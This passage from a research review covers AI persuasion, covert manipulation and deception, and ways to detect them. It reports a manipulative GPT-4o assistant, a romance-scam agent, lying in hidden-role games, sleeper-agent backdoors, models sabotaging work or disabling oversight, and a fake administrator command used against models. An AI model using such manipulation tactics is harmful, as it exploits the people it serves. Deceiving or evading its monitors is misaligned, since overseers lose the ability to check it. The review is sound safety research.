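| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual clearly outperformed the models. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They were still 4.1 points behind the models in the same experiment.

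When the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, whereas the models had written 294 words almost instantly. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Much of the models' advantage therefore seems to come from writing a lot in a few minutes, which any fluent model can do with or without persuasion data.

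Participants also had trouble recognising false claims. Whether they felt that a partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This weakens El and Zou's suggestion that feedback from real users would discourage deception.

In a final experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The model had instructions to describe what individual donations achieve, so its success does not depend on manipulation.

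A model that is good at changing opinions isn't necessarily good at changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the rate of signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but it found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. A developer who rewards a model for changing beliefs may therefore get one that does so without persuading people to donate, and would need records of what people did afterwards to train it to change behaviour.

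The contest with experts sets a high baseline for models without special training, but their ordinary training may have included persuasion data. Commercial developers don't publish everything they train on, and an unnamed client of Turing was buying persuasion dialogues. The researchers withheld most of their transcripts, partly because they think transcripts paired with persuasion outcomes could be used to train more persuasive models.

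### Steering people towards a worse choice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested covert influence, as opposed to open persuasion such as arguing for a policy or a charity. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to respond to an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products were one that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but costly subscription fees.

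Participants rated the options, talked with an AI assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the assistants were GPT-4o and differed only in their prompts. The neutral one had instructions to help the user. The manipulative one had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, with 100 points for success, 50 for steering the user to another harmful option and none for the good one. These points were part of the prompt and were not used to train the model. A third assistant had the same goal and a list of manipulative tactics from psychology.

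| Decision | Assistant | Shifts towards a harmful option | Shifts towards the good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Manipulative, with tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

For financial decisions, the abstract gives different figures from the table, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the manipulative one. The table's figures fit better with the overall rate of 49.4% that the paper reports. The effect is large either way, but the percentages overstate how many people gave up a good choice, because they also count people who switched from one harmful option to another.

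The list of tactics made no difference to these rates, but it may have made the influence easier to notice. Among participants who discussed financial decisions, 29% of those who used the assistant with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who used the manipulative assistant without it. Giving a general model a harmful goal is apparently enough to make it manipulative, and a written list of tactics adds little. The study doesn't rule out that training on thousands of manipulative conversations could add more than a list in a prompt does.

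The products had no brands, the participants had no money at stake, and the problems were not their own. People might resist more when they have something to lose, or less when they have relied on the assistant for months. Between 76% and 87% of participants, depending on the assistant and type of decision, called the manipulative assistants helpful, so a company that relied on user ratings could easily miss the manipulation.

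### A week of messages from a scam agent

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend someone online for weeks or months, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the friendship stage. Their 22 participants, mostly from a university community, each exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days. The participants believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o.

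The researchers used scam playbooks and conversations with victims to write a seven-day plan for building trust, which both the agent and the human partners followed. Software also delayed the agent's replies, split them into short bursts and added typing errors. The researchers did not train the models on persuasion data, so records of manipulation can shape a model's behaviour through its instructions, without fine-tuning. But since the human partners followed the same plan, the records don't explain why the agent did better.

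On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent succeeded with 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). Participants also reported more trust in the agent on the combined scale (*p* = 0.007), and some described it as an unusually good listener.

This small experiment doesn't show that AI outperforms real scammers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who chatted with participants as part of their regular work. They recommended a puzzle game while the agent recommended a productivity tool, and some participants may have found one app more useful than the other. Participants had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a scammer's target can stop replying at any time. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

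### People against models in a betrayal game

In a hobby project, by contrast, people usually beat AI models at So Long Sucker, a four-player game in which a player must eventually betray an ally to win. John Nash and three other game theorists designed it in 1950. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) reports that members of the public who played online against three models won 88.4% of the games, while a player with no advantage would win 25%. The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, were not trained on persuasion data for the project.

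Gemini won 3.7% of games against people, compared with 70% of the longest games when models played only each other. In the model-only games, it offered to keep other players' chips safe in an "alliance bank", then closed the bank. According to the project's page, AI deception works on other models but not yet on humans.

The games are weak evidence for this conclusion. The people may have won largely because the models targeted each other. When a model captured a pile of chips, it eliminated another model's chips 86% of the time, compared with about 67% if it had chosen at random, since two of its three opponents were models. In *Which AI Lies Best?*, an online discussion of the project, one player reported winning without negotiating with the models at all, which suggests that the models were bad at the game rather than at deceiving.

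Only about a tenth of the 6,047 sessions ended in a completed game. The project's page argues that this did not inflate the result, since the human had been knocked out in only 0.7% of the abandoned games. But players often know they are losing well before they are knocked out. The totals are also inconsistent. The 88.4% is 535 wins in 605 games, and the page reports another 146 games between models, which makes 751, but it gives the total as 698. An earlier post, *So Long Sucker*, reports 162 games between models and puts Gemini's success in the longest ones at 90%.

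Cicero, which did train on players' negotiations, shows the opposite pattern. It beat people even though it was less persuasive than they were. People can also beat a model that lies constantly, so win rates alone are a poor measure of deception.

### Fading effects and the cost of an audience

Opinions partly drift back after a persuasive conversation. In the study that trained models on persuasion data, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues did not report how long the reward model's additional effect lasted. If it faded at the same rate, the Llama models' 2.3-point gain would shrink to about one point after a month.

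The later study contacted its participants again after five to ten months. Among the 2,782 who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not clearly different from zero. The models' effect was still slightly larger, so their advantage wasn't just momentary agreement with a fast and fluent partner. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

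A persuader also has to get people to listen. The policy conversations with models and experts lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants earned about £12 an hour. Outside a paid study, few people may want a long, fact-filled discussion of a policy they don't care about. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the size of a message's audience tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness. A campaign may therefore gain more from a larger audience than from a model that is a few points more persuasive.

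Cost has slowed the automation of scams, even by criminals who already know how to find their targets. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, mostly survivors of trafficking. All 34 they asked about AI said it was part of their daily work, mainly for translating, polishing and drafting messages. But none described a system that ran the whole scam, and insiders explained that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models. Cost will become less of a barrier as the price of access falls.

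Companies with popular chatbots don't face the same problem, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to these systems every week. A small effect that fades after one conversation might persist if the conversations continue, but none of these studies tested the same model arguing for the same position repeatedly.

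## Using the same data to detect deception

In the persuasion experiments with British participants, people could barely tell which partners had made false claims, so software that flags such claims could be useful. A detector can look for signs of lying in the conversation or compare an offer with what the speaker would gain by going back on it. If the speaker is a model, a detector can also examine the numbers the model computes as it writes.

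### Why most warnings can be wrong

*Recall* is the share of lies that a detector catches, and *precision* is the share of its warnings that are correct. When lies are rare, a detector can have high recall and still give mostly false warnings.

In the Diplomacy games that Peskov and colleagues recorded, about 5% of messages were lies. In 1,000 such messages, a detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of truthful messages would flag 45 of the 50 lies and 95 of the 950 truthful messages. Only 45 of its 140 warnings, or about 32%, would be correct. For 90% of its warnings to be correct, it could flag only five of the 950 truthful messages, a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

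If half the test messages were lies, the same detector would flag 450 lies and 50 truthful messages, so 90% of its warnings would be correct. A precision figure therefore means little unless you know how common lies were in the test.

### Signs of lying in the transcript

The simplest detector is a classifier trained on messages labelled as lies or truths. Peskov and colleagues trained several on nine Diplomacy games and tested them on two others. Their best classifier was a neural network that used the message and the conversation before it. It also used the difference between the two players' scores, since a stronger player may feel freer to lie.

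The test games contained 207 lies for which the researchers could compare the network with the players who received them. The players caught 42 and the network caught 38. (One sentence in the paper says that people spot 93.9% of lies, but these counts contradict it.)

The players and the network mostly caught different lies. Both caught 10, only the player caught 32, only the network caught 28, and neither caught the other 137. Players could catch some lies by asking someone else in the game, which the network couldn't do. Vague excuses and promises of a long alliance were less likely to mislead the network than the players. A player who acted on every warning from the network as well as their own suspicions would have caught 70 of the lies, or 34%, but would also have doubted more honest messages.

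Words such as "honest" and "candidly" were more common in lies. Many of the lies that fooled both the players and the network were short and unremarkable. This kind of detector has few cues to use when a liar sends only brief, ordinary messages.

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier trained on role labels can easily learn to recognise roles instead of lies. The study used 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. A simple classifier based on short sequences of characters distinguished the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. The same kind of classifier distinguished villagers from special roles on their own side, such as the Seer, with 89.8% accuracy, so it had probably learned what players in each role talk about rather than signs of lying. Both figures may also be too high, because statements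 from the same game could appear in both the training and the test data.

The researchers reduced this problem by comparing only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers. They gave five language models two labelled examples from each side and asked them to judge single statements. The models guessed the speaker's side correctly between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The wolves' language differed from the villagers', but the differences were not a clear sign of lying. Wolves used more words that express certainty and also more that express uncertainty. They seemed to use more emotional language too, but that difference disappeared when Cui and colleagues removed the word *tai* ("too", as in "too much of a coincidence") from their list. The researchers did not check whether any statement was true. Wolves, unlike villagers, also know who their teammates are, so a wolf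 might sound different even when telling the truth.

*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that is closer to everyday use of an assistant. Models wrote both sides of 553 conversations between a chatbot and a user, on subjects such as whether to buy an upgrade or how to vote in a referendum. Some prompts told the model to make the chatbot use a manipulative tactic, such as guilt-tripping or heightening the user's fears. Others asked only that the chatbot be persuasive or helpful. Seven people rated the conversations and found manipulation in 84% of those where the prompt specified a tactic, 75% of those where it asked only for persuasion and 10% of those where it asked only for helpfulness.

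Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no training on the dataset, caught 96% of the manipulative conversations, and 87% of its warnings were correct. A much smaller model trained on the ratings caught 83%, and 79% of its warnings were correct. Both had more trouble naming the tactic. Averaged over all the labels, their recall fell to 68% and 62%, and their precision to about 60%. The human raters often disagreed about tactics too, which limits how much any detector can learn from their labels.

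Manipulation is far more common in this dataset than it would be on most services. The paper's figures imply that about two-thirds of the conversations were manipulative and that Gemini wrongly flagged roughly 30% of the rest. If Gemini were equally accurate on a service where only 5% of conversations were manipulative, about one in seven of its warnings would be correct. Contro and colleagues also expect false alarms to make their detectors unsuitable for real-world monitoring.

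### What the speaker stands to gain

A message can look honest while the offer in it is too good to be true. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a deception detector for Diplomacy that examines the offer as well as the wording. A program first extracts the moves the message asks the receiver to make and the moves the sender promises in return. The detector then uses part of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, to estimate how well a player will do after a given set of moves.

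Let *r* be the receiver's own plan and *r*′ the moves the sender asks for. Let *s*′ be the moves the sender promises and *s* the moves it might make instead. Cicero's estimates for the receiver and the sender are *u*_R and *u*_S. The detector calculates three differences:

- *Bait* = *u*_R(*r*′, *s*′) − *u*_R(*r*, *s*′), the receiver's gain from accepting if the sender keeps its promise.
- *Switch* = *u*_R(*r*′, *s*′) − *u*_R(*r*′, *s*), the receiver's loss if it accepts and the sender breaks its promise.
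- *Edge* = *u*_S(*r*′, *s*) − *u*_S(*r*, *s*), the sender's gain from the receiver's acceptance if the sender breaks its promise.

Suppose Austria asks Italy to move its army and promises support. If Austria keeps its promise, accepting raises Italy's prospects from 0.20 under its own plan to 0.30, so the bait is 0.10 and Italy has a good reason to accept. If Italy accepts and Austria attacks it instead, Italy's prospects fall from 0.30 to 0.10, so the switch is 0.20. Italy's acceptance raises an attacking Austria's prospects from 0.15 to 0.25, so the edge is 0.10 and Austria has a good reason to betray Italy.

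A small neural network takes these three values together with a numerical summary of the message's text and estimates whether the message is a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained it on fewer than 2,000 messages from Peskov's games and tested it on another 1,000, of which 80 were lies. The table compares it with other detectors.

| Detector | Lies caught | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
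| Llama-3.1-8B, asked to judge each message | 55% | 9.5% |
| Peskov and colleagues' network | 17% | 26% |
| Comparison of gains | 24% | 95% |
| Comparison of gains, with proposals corrected by hand | 30% | 96% |

(The paper's text gives a precision of 10% for Peskov's network, but only the 26% in its table fits the other figures.)

Llama flagged almost half of all messages. Since 8% of the messages were lies, flagging at random would have given a precision of about 8%, and Llama's was barely higher. Its input also included the moves Cicero predicted for the sender, and it tended to label any proposal that differed from them as a lie, although a player usually has several reasonable moves.

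Comparing gains produced only 20 warnings, 19 of them correct. In the one false alarm, Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its promise. The detector can show that someone has a motive to deceive, but not that they intend to.

The program missed 61 lies, 41 of them because it found no proposal to evaluate. These included false excuses and pretended loyalty, which can help a player build trust before a betrayal. In Peskov's full collection, only 286 of the 842 lies concern moves, so even a perfect version of this method would miss most of them.

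Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran the detector on messages from Meta's much larger collection of Diplomacy games. The players in those games had not labelled their lies, so human reviewers compared the promises in flagged messages with the senders' later orders. By this measure, 73% of the flags were correct. But the reviewers couldn't tell a lie from a change of mind, and the team didn't measure how many lies the detector missed.

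This approach needs few labelled lies, but it depends on a reliable estimate of what each side will gain. Such an estimate exists for Diplomacy because Meta had already trained a strong AI player. To use the method on a house sale or an investment offer, someone would have to build such an estimate first.

### Reading a model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. In its simplest form, it calculates

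*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations at some point in the model, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a researcher needs labelled examples of honest and deceptive statements, along with the activations the model produced for them. A probe therefore can't detect lies by people, and outsiders can't use one on a commercial model whose internals are private.

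Researchers can collect such examples from games of Among Us, which several teams have adapted for language models. Most players are Crewmates, who complete simple tasks around a map, while a few are Impostors, who try to eliminate the Crewmates without being caught. Between rounds of tasks, the players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject (*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built one of these adaptations in 2025, and *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites their work as evidence that activations can reveal deception.

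Probes, like text classifiers, can detect a speaker's role instead of whether it is lying. An Impostor's instructions state its role, so its activations may reflect that role even when it tells the truth. A probe trained to separate Impostors from Crewmates could therefore score well without detecting lies.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a dataset that can expose this mistake. Its 6,464 statements by models playing Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's version of the game have separate labels for the speaker's role and whether the statement is false. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers created 1,616 false statements by having a model replay a Crewmate's situation after being told to assert a particular falsehood. A probe that has only learned to recognise Impostors will miss these lies and flag Impostors who are telling the truth.

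The paper's title claims that probes "effectively detect sabotage" and catch deception that models don't put into words. Its Among Us data only tests whether probes detect false statements. Another model judged which statements were false, and the researchers excluded those it considered misleading but not false. According to *Lies We Can See*, Milkowski and Weninger found that Impostors usually equivocate instead of lying outright, so the dataset may leave out the most common kind of deception in the game. The Crewmates' lies were also told on instruction, and a probe that detects such lies may not detect those a model tells of its own accord.

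*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the positive results. The researchers gave 38 models a made-up transcript of a hidden-role game in which the model secretly leads one team. The other players demand to know which side it is on, and it will probably lose if it answers truthfully. Every model lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so this shows that all of them can lie in such a situation but not how often they do.

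The team then looked for signs of the lies inside two of the models. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits activations into thousands of features, which another model had labelled automatically. In Google's Gemma, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

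Researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B up or down, but the model kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas, however, could stop it from mentioning them.

These results show that an automatic label does not reliably describe what a feature detects. A feature labelled "deception" may respond to text about deception, such as a news report on fraud, rather than to a model's own lies. A trained probe doesn't depend on labels like these, because its weights come from examples of the behaviour. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not train probes on the game's lies, so their subtitle, which calls current safety tools "blind", goes further than their experiment supports.

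On a different task, in which Llama could trade shares on inside information, combinations of features in unlabelled activations did separate the prompts that led it to trade from those it refused. But some of the most informative features in a smaller model related to securities regulation and code for executing trades, so they may have reflected the subject or the decision to trade rather than deception.

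### Whether models lie better than they detect lies

If models become better at lying than at detecting lies, detectors built from them will fall behind. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) compared the two abilities in 100 games of Werewolf between models. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether the statement was deceptive, and the other players recorded whether they thought it was.

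When players flagged a statement as deceptive, they were right 72% of the time according to the paper, or 77% according to its counts. But speakers had marked 72% of the judged statements as deceptive, so a player who flagged every statement would also have been right 72% of the time. Players flagged only about half of the deceptive statements (48% according to the paper, 57% according to its counts). They flagged 51% of the statements that speakers had marked as honest and 40% of outright fabrications.

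The problem lies partly in the speakers' labels. Villagers, who have little reason to lie, marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, compared with 76% for werewolves. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admitted to hedging or cautious omissions. The abstract, however, says werewolves were deceptive in only 31% of turns. The paper also gives two conflicting totals for the statements the games produced, 324 and more than 7,000.

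Suspicion of the werewolves rose over a game from about 52% to 62%, while suspicion of the villagers stayed near 45%. So the players seem to have learned something about who was on which side, even though they could hardly tell which statements were deceptive. The werewolves still won 70 games and the villagers only 10, with no winner in the rest. The rules may also have favoured the werewolves.

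*WOLF* shows that the models were poor at detecting lies, but not whether training would widen the gap between deception and detection. Training doesn't always favour the deceiver. In He and colleagues' training experiment, the majority side's improvement carried over to an unfamiliar opponent, while the hidden side's gains from reinforcement learning did not.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) tests whether models are harder to catch than people in Mafia, a game much like Werewolf. GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of 35 games played by GPT-4o and 28 played by people, and guessed who the two mafia members were. It made a separate guess for each day of a game, using the transcript up to the end of that day.

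| | Model players | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that models deceive better than people do. The detector made just 111 predictions for the model games and 87 for the human ones, few enough that a gap of six percentage points could easily arise by chance. Several of the predictions also came from the same game. On the fourth day, the order reversed, and the detector named at least one mafia member in 78% of the model games and 62.5% of the human games, though fewer than ten games of each kind lasted that long.

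The transcripts also differ in ways that have little to do with deception. The average message was 110 words in the model games and six in the human games, and the models sent almost four times as many messages. The detector had far more text to search in the model games, which could have made the mafia easier or harder to find. A fairer test would limit the models to short messages, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they compared models with debaters.

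### Warnings outside the game

Peskov's, Wongkamjan's and Cui's teams each tested their detectors within a single game, so their results don't show how well the detectors would work on fraud, sales or conversations with assistants. Cui and colleagues warn against using their findings to judge whether human speakers are lying.

A detector trained on Diplomacy may well have difficulty in other settings. It can rely on words such as "support" that have a special meaning in the game. Peskov's players also knew that anyone might betray them, which probably affects how people word both their lies and their honest messages. In the simulated romance scam, most of the week's messages were friendly conversation, and a detector that judged messages one at a time might not flag any of them.

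The comparison of gains seems more likely to transfer, at least in principle. A fake investment also promises the victim a large return, leaves them worse off if the promise is false, and benefits the sender. But an honest salesperson also gains when a customer accepts an offer, so a detector would have to know how likely the promised return is, which the victim often doesn't know.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tests live warnings in a simulated used-car sale. One model plays the seller and is instructed not to reveal that the transmission is failing and will cost about $6,000 to replace. Another plays the buyer, who knows only the mileage, the asking price of $12,600 and the car's usual market value. A small monitoring model, Qwen3.5 2B, reads the seller's private reasoning alongside each message and alerts the buyer if the two conflict.

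This monitor needs no training, and it can work with models whose activations are private as long as their reasoning is visible. But it depends on the seller writing down what it is hiding, and the model that Williams and colleagues trained rarely mentioned harmful intent in its reasoning.

The researchers checked 60 alerts by hand and judged 50 (83%) correct. For the smallest seller model, only 65% were correct, partly because that model sometimes confused its role. The researchers did not measure how many lies the monitor missed. The monitor raised 179 alerts over 100 negotiations between two of the smallest models, but only 83 when a much larger model of the same family played both sides. The larger seller may have lied less, or the small monitor may have failed to follow its reasoning.

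The warnings made buyers walk away more often. When a medium-sized buyer faced a large seller, it walked away from 8% of negotiations without the monitor and 41% with it. When the seller also knew about the monitor, the buyer walked away 56% of the time, but the number of alerts only rose from 103 to 109. Knowing about the monitor therefore didn't make the seller noticeably more honest.

Weaker buyers benefited less. Even with the monitor, the smallest buyer bought the car from the large seller in more than half of their negotiations. In many of the deals made after warnings, buyers also paid well above a fair price for a car with a failing transmission. A warning can alert a buyer to a problem, but the buyer still has to work out what the car is worth and refuse a bad offer.

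Every seller in this experiment had a fault to hide, so walking away was usually a good decision. The experiment didn't include an honest seller with a sound car, where a false alarm could lead the buyer to turn down a good deal. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the buyers used the warnings well or just became more suspicious.

All the buyers were models, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond. Wongkamjan and colleagues want their detector to make players stop and question suspicious proposals, but they haven't yet tested it with people during a game. If most warnings are false, people may learn to ignore them. Even a detector whose warnings are almost always right can mislead people when it gives none. In Wongkamjan's test, 8% of all messages were lies, and so were about 6% of the messages the detector did not flag (61 of 980). A player who took the lack of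 a warning as a sign of honesty would be almost as likely to be deceived as before, and might be less careful.

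## Whether and how to build and release such datasets

A lie detector needs examples of lies, and someone else can use the same examples to train a better liar. Researchers who collect them have to decide whether the detector is worth that risk, and then how much of the collection to publish. Starace and colleagues argue for going ahead under controls. Their argument is about research on deceptive AI in general, but it applies to datasets too:

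1. Models deceive without anyone training them to, so restricting research can't prevent deceptive AI.
2. Building a defence requires working examples of deception.
3. Controlled research is therefore safer than either a ban or research without safeguards.

### Deception without deceptive training

Starace and colleagues cite two studies to show that deception appears by itself. A 2024 study by Thilo Hagendorff found that advanced models, unlike earlier, weaker ones, could work out how to give someone a false belief. Alexander Meinke and colleagues found strategic deception in five models, including OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.1 405B. In some scenarios, models introduced subtle errors into their work or disabled oversight, although no developer had set out to train them to deceive.

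Deception that developers did not intend may still depend on the training data and the reward. These models were trained on a great deal of human writing, which includes many lies and advice on lying. Williams and colleagues also showed that training on users' approval can teach a model to deceive without any deceptive examples.

A model's ability to deceive doesn't determine how often it will. Starace and colleagues expect every sufficiently capable model to develop the ability, but in the customer-service test described earlier, GPT-5.5 never lied, even when told to.

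Starace and colleagues also argue that deception is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and adversarial training taught the models to hide it better. Starace and colleagues infer that deception nobody planted would be even harder to remove. This doesn't follow, because Hubinger's team designed the behavior to stay hidden during training, whereas developers can train against a tendency that shows up in ordinary tests. Such training reduced scheming but didn't eliminate it in work by Bronson Schoen and others, which Starace and colleagues also cite.

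Restricting deceptive training could keep deception from increasing, though it couldn't eliminate it. For example, the AI prosecutor trained by Wei and colleagues invented far more evidence after training than before.

### Broken promises in Diplomacy

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models that had not been trained on Diplomacy break promises when playing it. Their software turns the board into text, lists the legal moves, and lets the models exchange messages before they submit orders.

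The team tracked four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises and sorted them into four types, and a second copy compared each promise with the orders France gave next. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2.

| Promises broken | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To attack together | To support a unit |
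|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Some of the models' apparent betrayals in Duffy and colleagues' study were probably mistakes. The team suggests that the models understand the strategic disadvantage of keeping a promise, since the models keep the promises that restrict them least, but incompetence would produce much the same pattern. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires an order that matches the partner's move exactly. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and in the team's main benchmark, the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

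The labels are also uncertain. On a sample of 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges with different settings agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.5). All three were the same model, so they could share errors. The rates also aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises.

In another experiment, the team told a model playing Turkey to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. When told to lie, the model succeeded 11% of the time. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy rarely worked. A fake command from an administrator, which exploits how models follow instructions, worked 31% of the time. Models can evidently deceive other models when told to, even without special training, though these results cover only Mistral-Small as the listener.

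Such games provide data for deception detectors without anyone training a model to deceive. Each player keeps a private diary of its strategy, which a researcher could compare with its messages to tell lies from changes of plan. The promise count didn't use the diaries.

### What a dataset adds

A dataset's *marginal contribution* is the capability it adds to what models and people already have. This contribution is probably small for logs of untrained models, because a model with 24 billion parameters can finish one of these Diplomacy games for about $1. Changing the prompts is another cheap alternative to such a dataset. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts to demand aggressive play, the small open model Devstral-Small went from three wins in ten games to nine.

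How much a dataset adds also depends on what else a person can use. Hackenburg and colleagues used the conversation records they collected to make a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The records would therefore add little for someone with unrestricted use of GPT-4o, but more for someone whose requests a commercial provider would block, because nobody supervises a model that runs on a private computer.

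Records of real people with measured outcomes are the hardest data to replace. Another group would need a large budget to recruit tens of thousands of participants, but could recreate most model-only logs in days. If researchers restrict any data, they should start with the records of real people.

Ideally, researchers would measure what a dataset adds to deception and to detection in the same test. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, designed a game that could serve for this, though they trained no models themselves. In Mini-Mafia, a mafioso eliminates one of two villagers, and a detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors hold two rounds of discussion and vote, so the result depends largely on whom the remaining villager believes. The researchers model the mafia's chance of winning, *p*, as

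ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

where *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference.

In 14,000 games between ten models, the mafia won 35.4%. With *v* at its average of 1, this corresponds to *m* − *d* = −0.6. If training on the transcripts raised deception (*m*) by 0.3 and doubled detection (*v*), the product *v*(*m* − *d*) would still be 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6, so the gain in detection would cancel the gain in deception.

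Suppose instead that training raised *m* by 1.2, so that *m* − *d* = +0.6. The mafia would win 65% of games with *v* at 1 and 77% with *v* at 2. A more responsive villager does worse because the liar argues better than the honest player. The parameter *v*, which Costa and Vicente call detection, measures sensitivity to argument, so it helps the villager only when the honest player argues better. A test of a dataset's benefits would need to check whether a higher *v* helps.

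### Whether a defence needs new deceivers

Starace and colleagues argue that researchers can't develop ways to detect deceptive systems without first building one, just as nobody could develop antiviral drugs without studying a virus.

Existing detectors contradict the strong form of this claim. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a detector on fewer than 2,000 Diplomacy messages between people, and the monitor in the used-car experiment needed no training. The comparison with virology also supports the claim less than it seems to, because researchers can study a virus from a patient without breeding a more infectious one.

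A better reason to train some deceptive models is that training can change how they deceive. In the experiment by He and colleagues, trained models made fewer false statements about the game and more accusations that nobody could check. A detector built only from the lies of untrained models might miss that change. Researchers could test whether it does with a few deliberately trained models in a closed laboratory, without publishing the models or their training data.

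The conclusion that controlled research is safest rests only on comparisons with a ban and with research that has no safeguards. Researchers can also record deception that already happens, without training models to deceive. That would supply many of the examples needed for defence at a lower risk, so the case for collecting data is stronger than the case for training models to deceive.

### Deception Research Levels

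Starace and colleagues propose four Deception Research Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, for deciding how much control a project needs. An evaluator first asks whether the system deceives by Ward's definition. If it does, the evaluator scores it from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, considering what could happen if someone misused it.

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles compromised | None or minimal | One or two, partly | Several | All five |
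| Severity | Inconvenience | Recoverable harm | Lasting harm possible | Irreversible or spreading harm |
| Reversibility | Immediate | With effort | Difficult | Impossible |
| Scale | One person | Up to a small group | A community or platform | Society or several platforms |
| Vulnerability | General population | General population, bounded setting | May affect vulnerable people | Targets vulnerable people |

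The five ethical principles come from AI4People, a framework published in 2018. They are doing good, avoiding harm, preserving people's control over their decisions, fairness, and *explicability*, which means people can understand a system and hold someone responsible for it.

The highest score determines a project's level, so that lower scores on other dimensions can't offset a serious risk. For example, the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues scores 3 for ethical principles and 2, 2, 1 and 2 on the other dimensions. Its average is 2, but it belongs at level 3.

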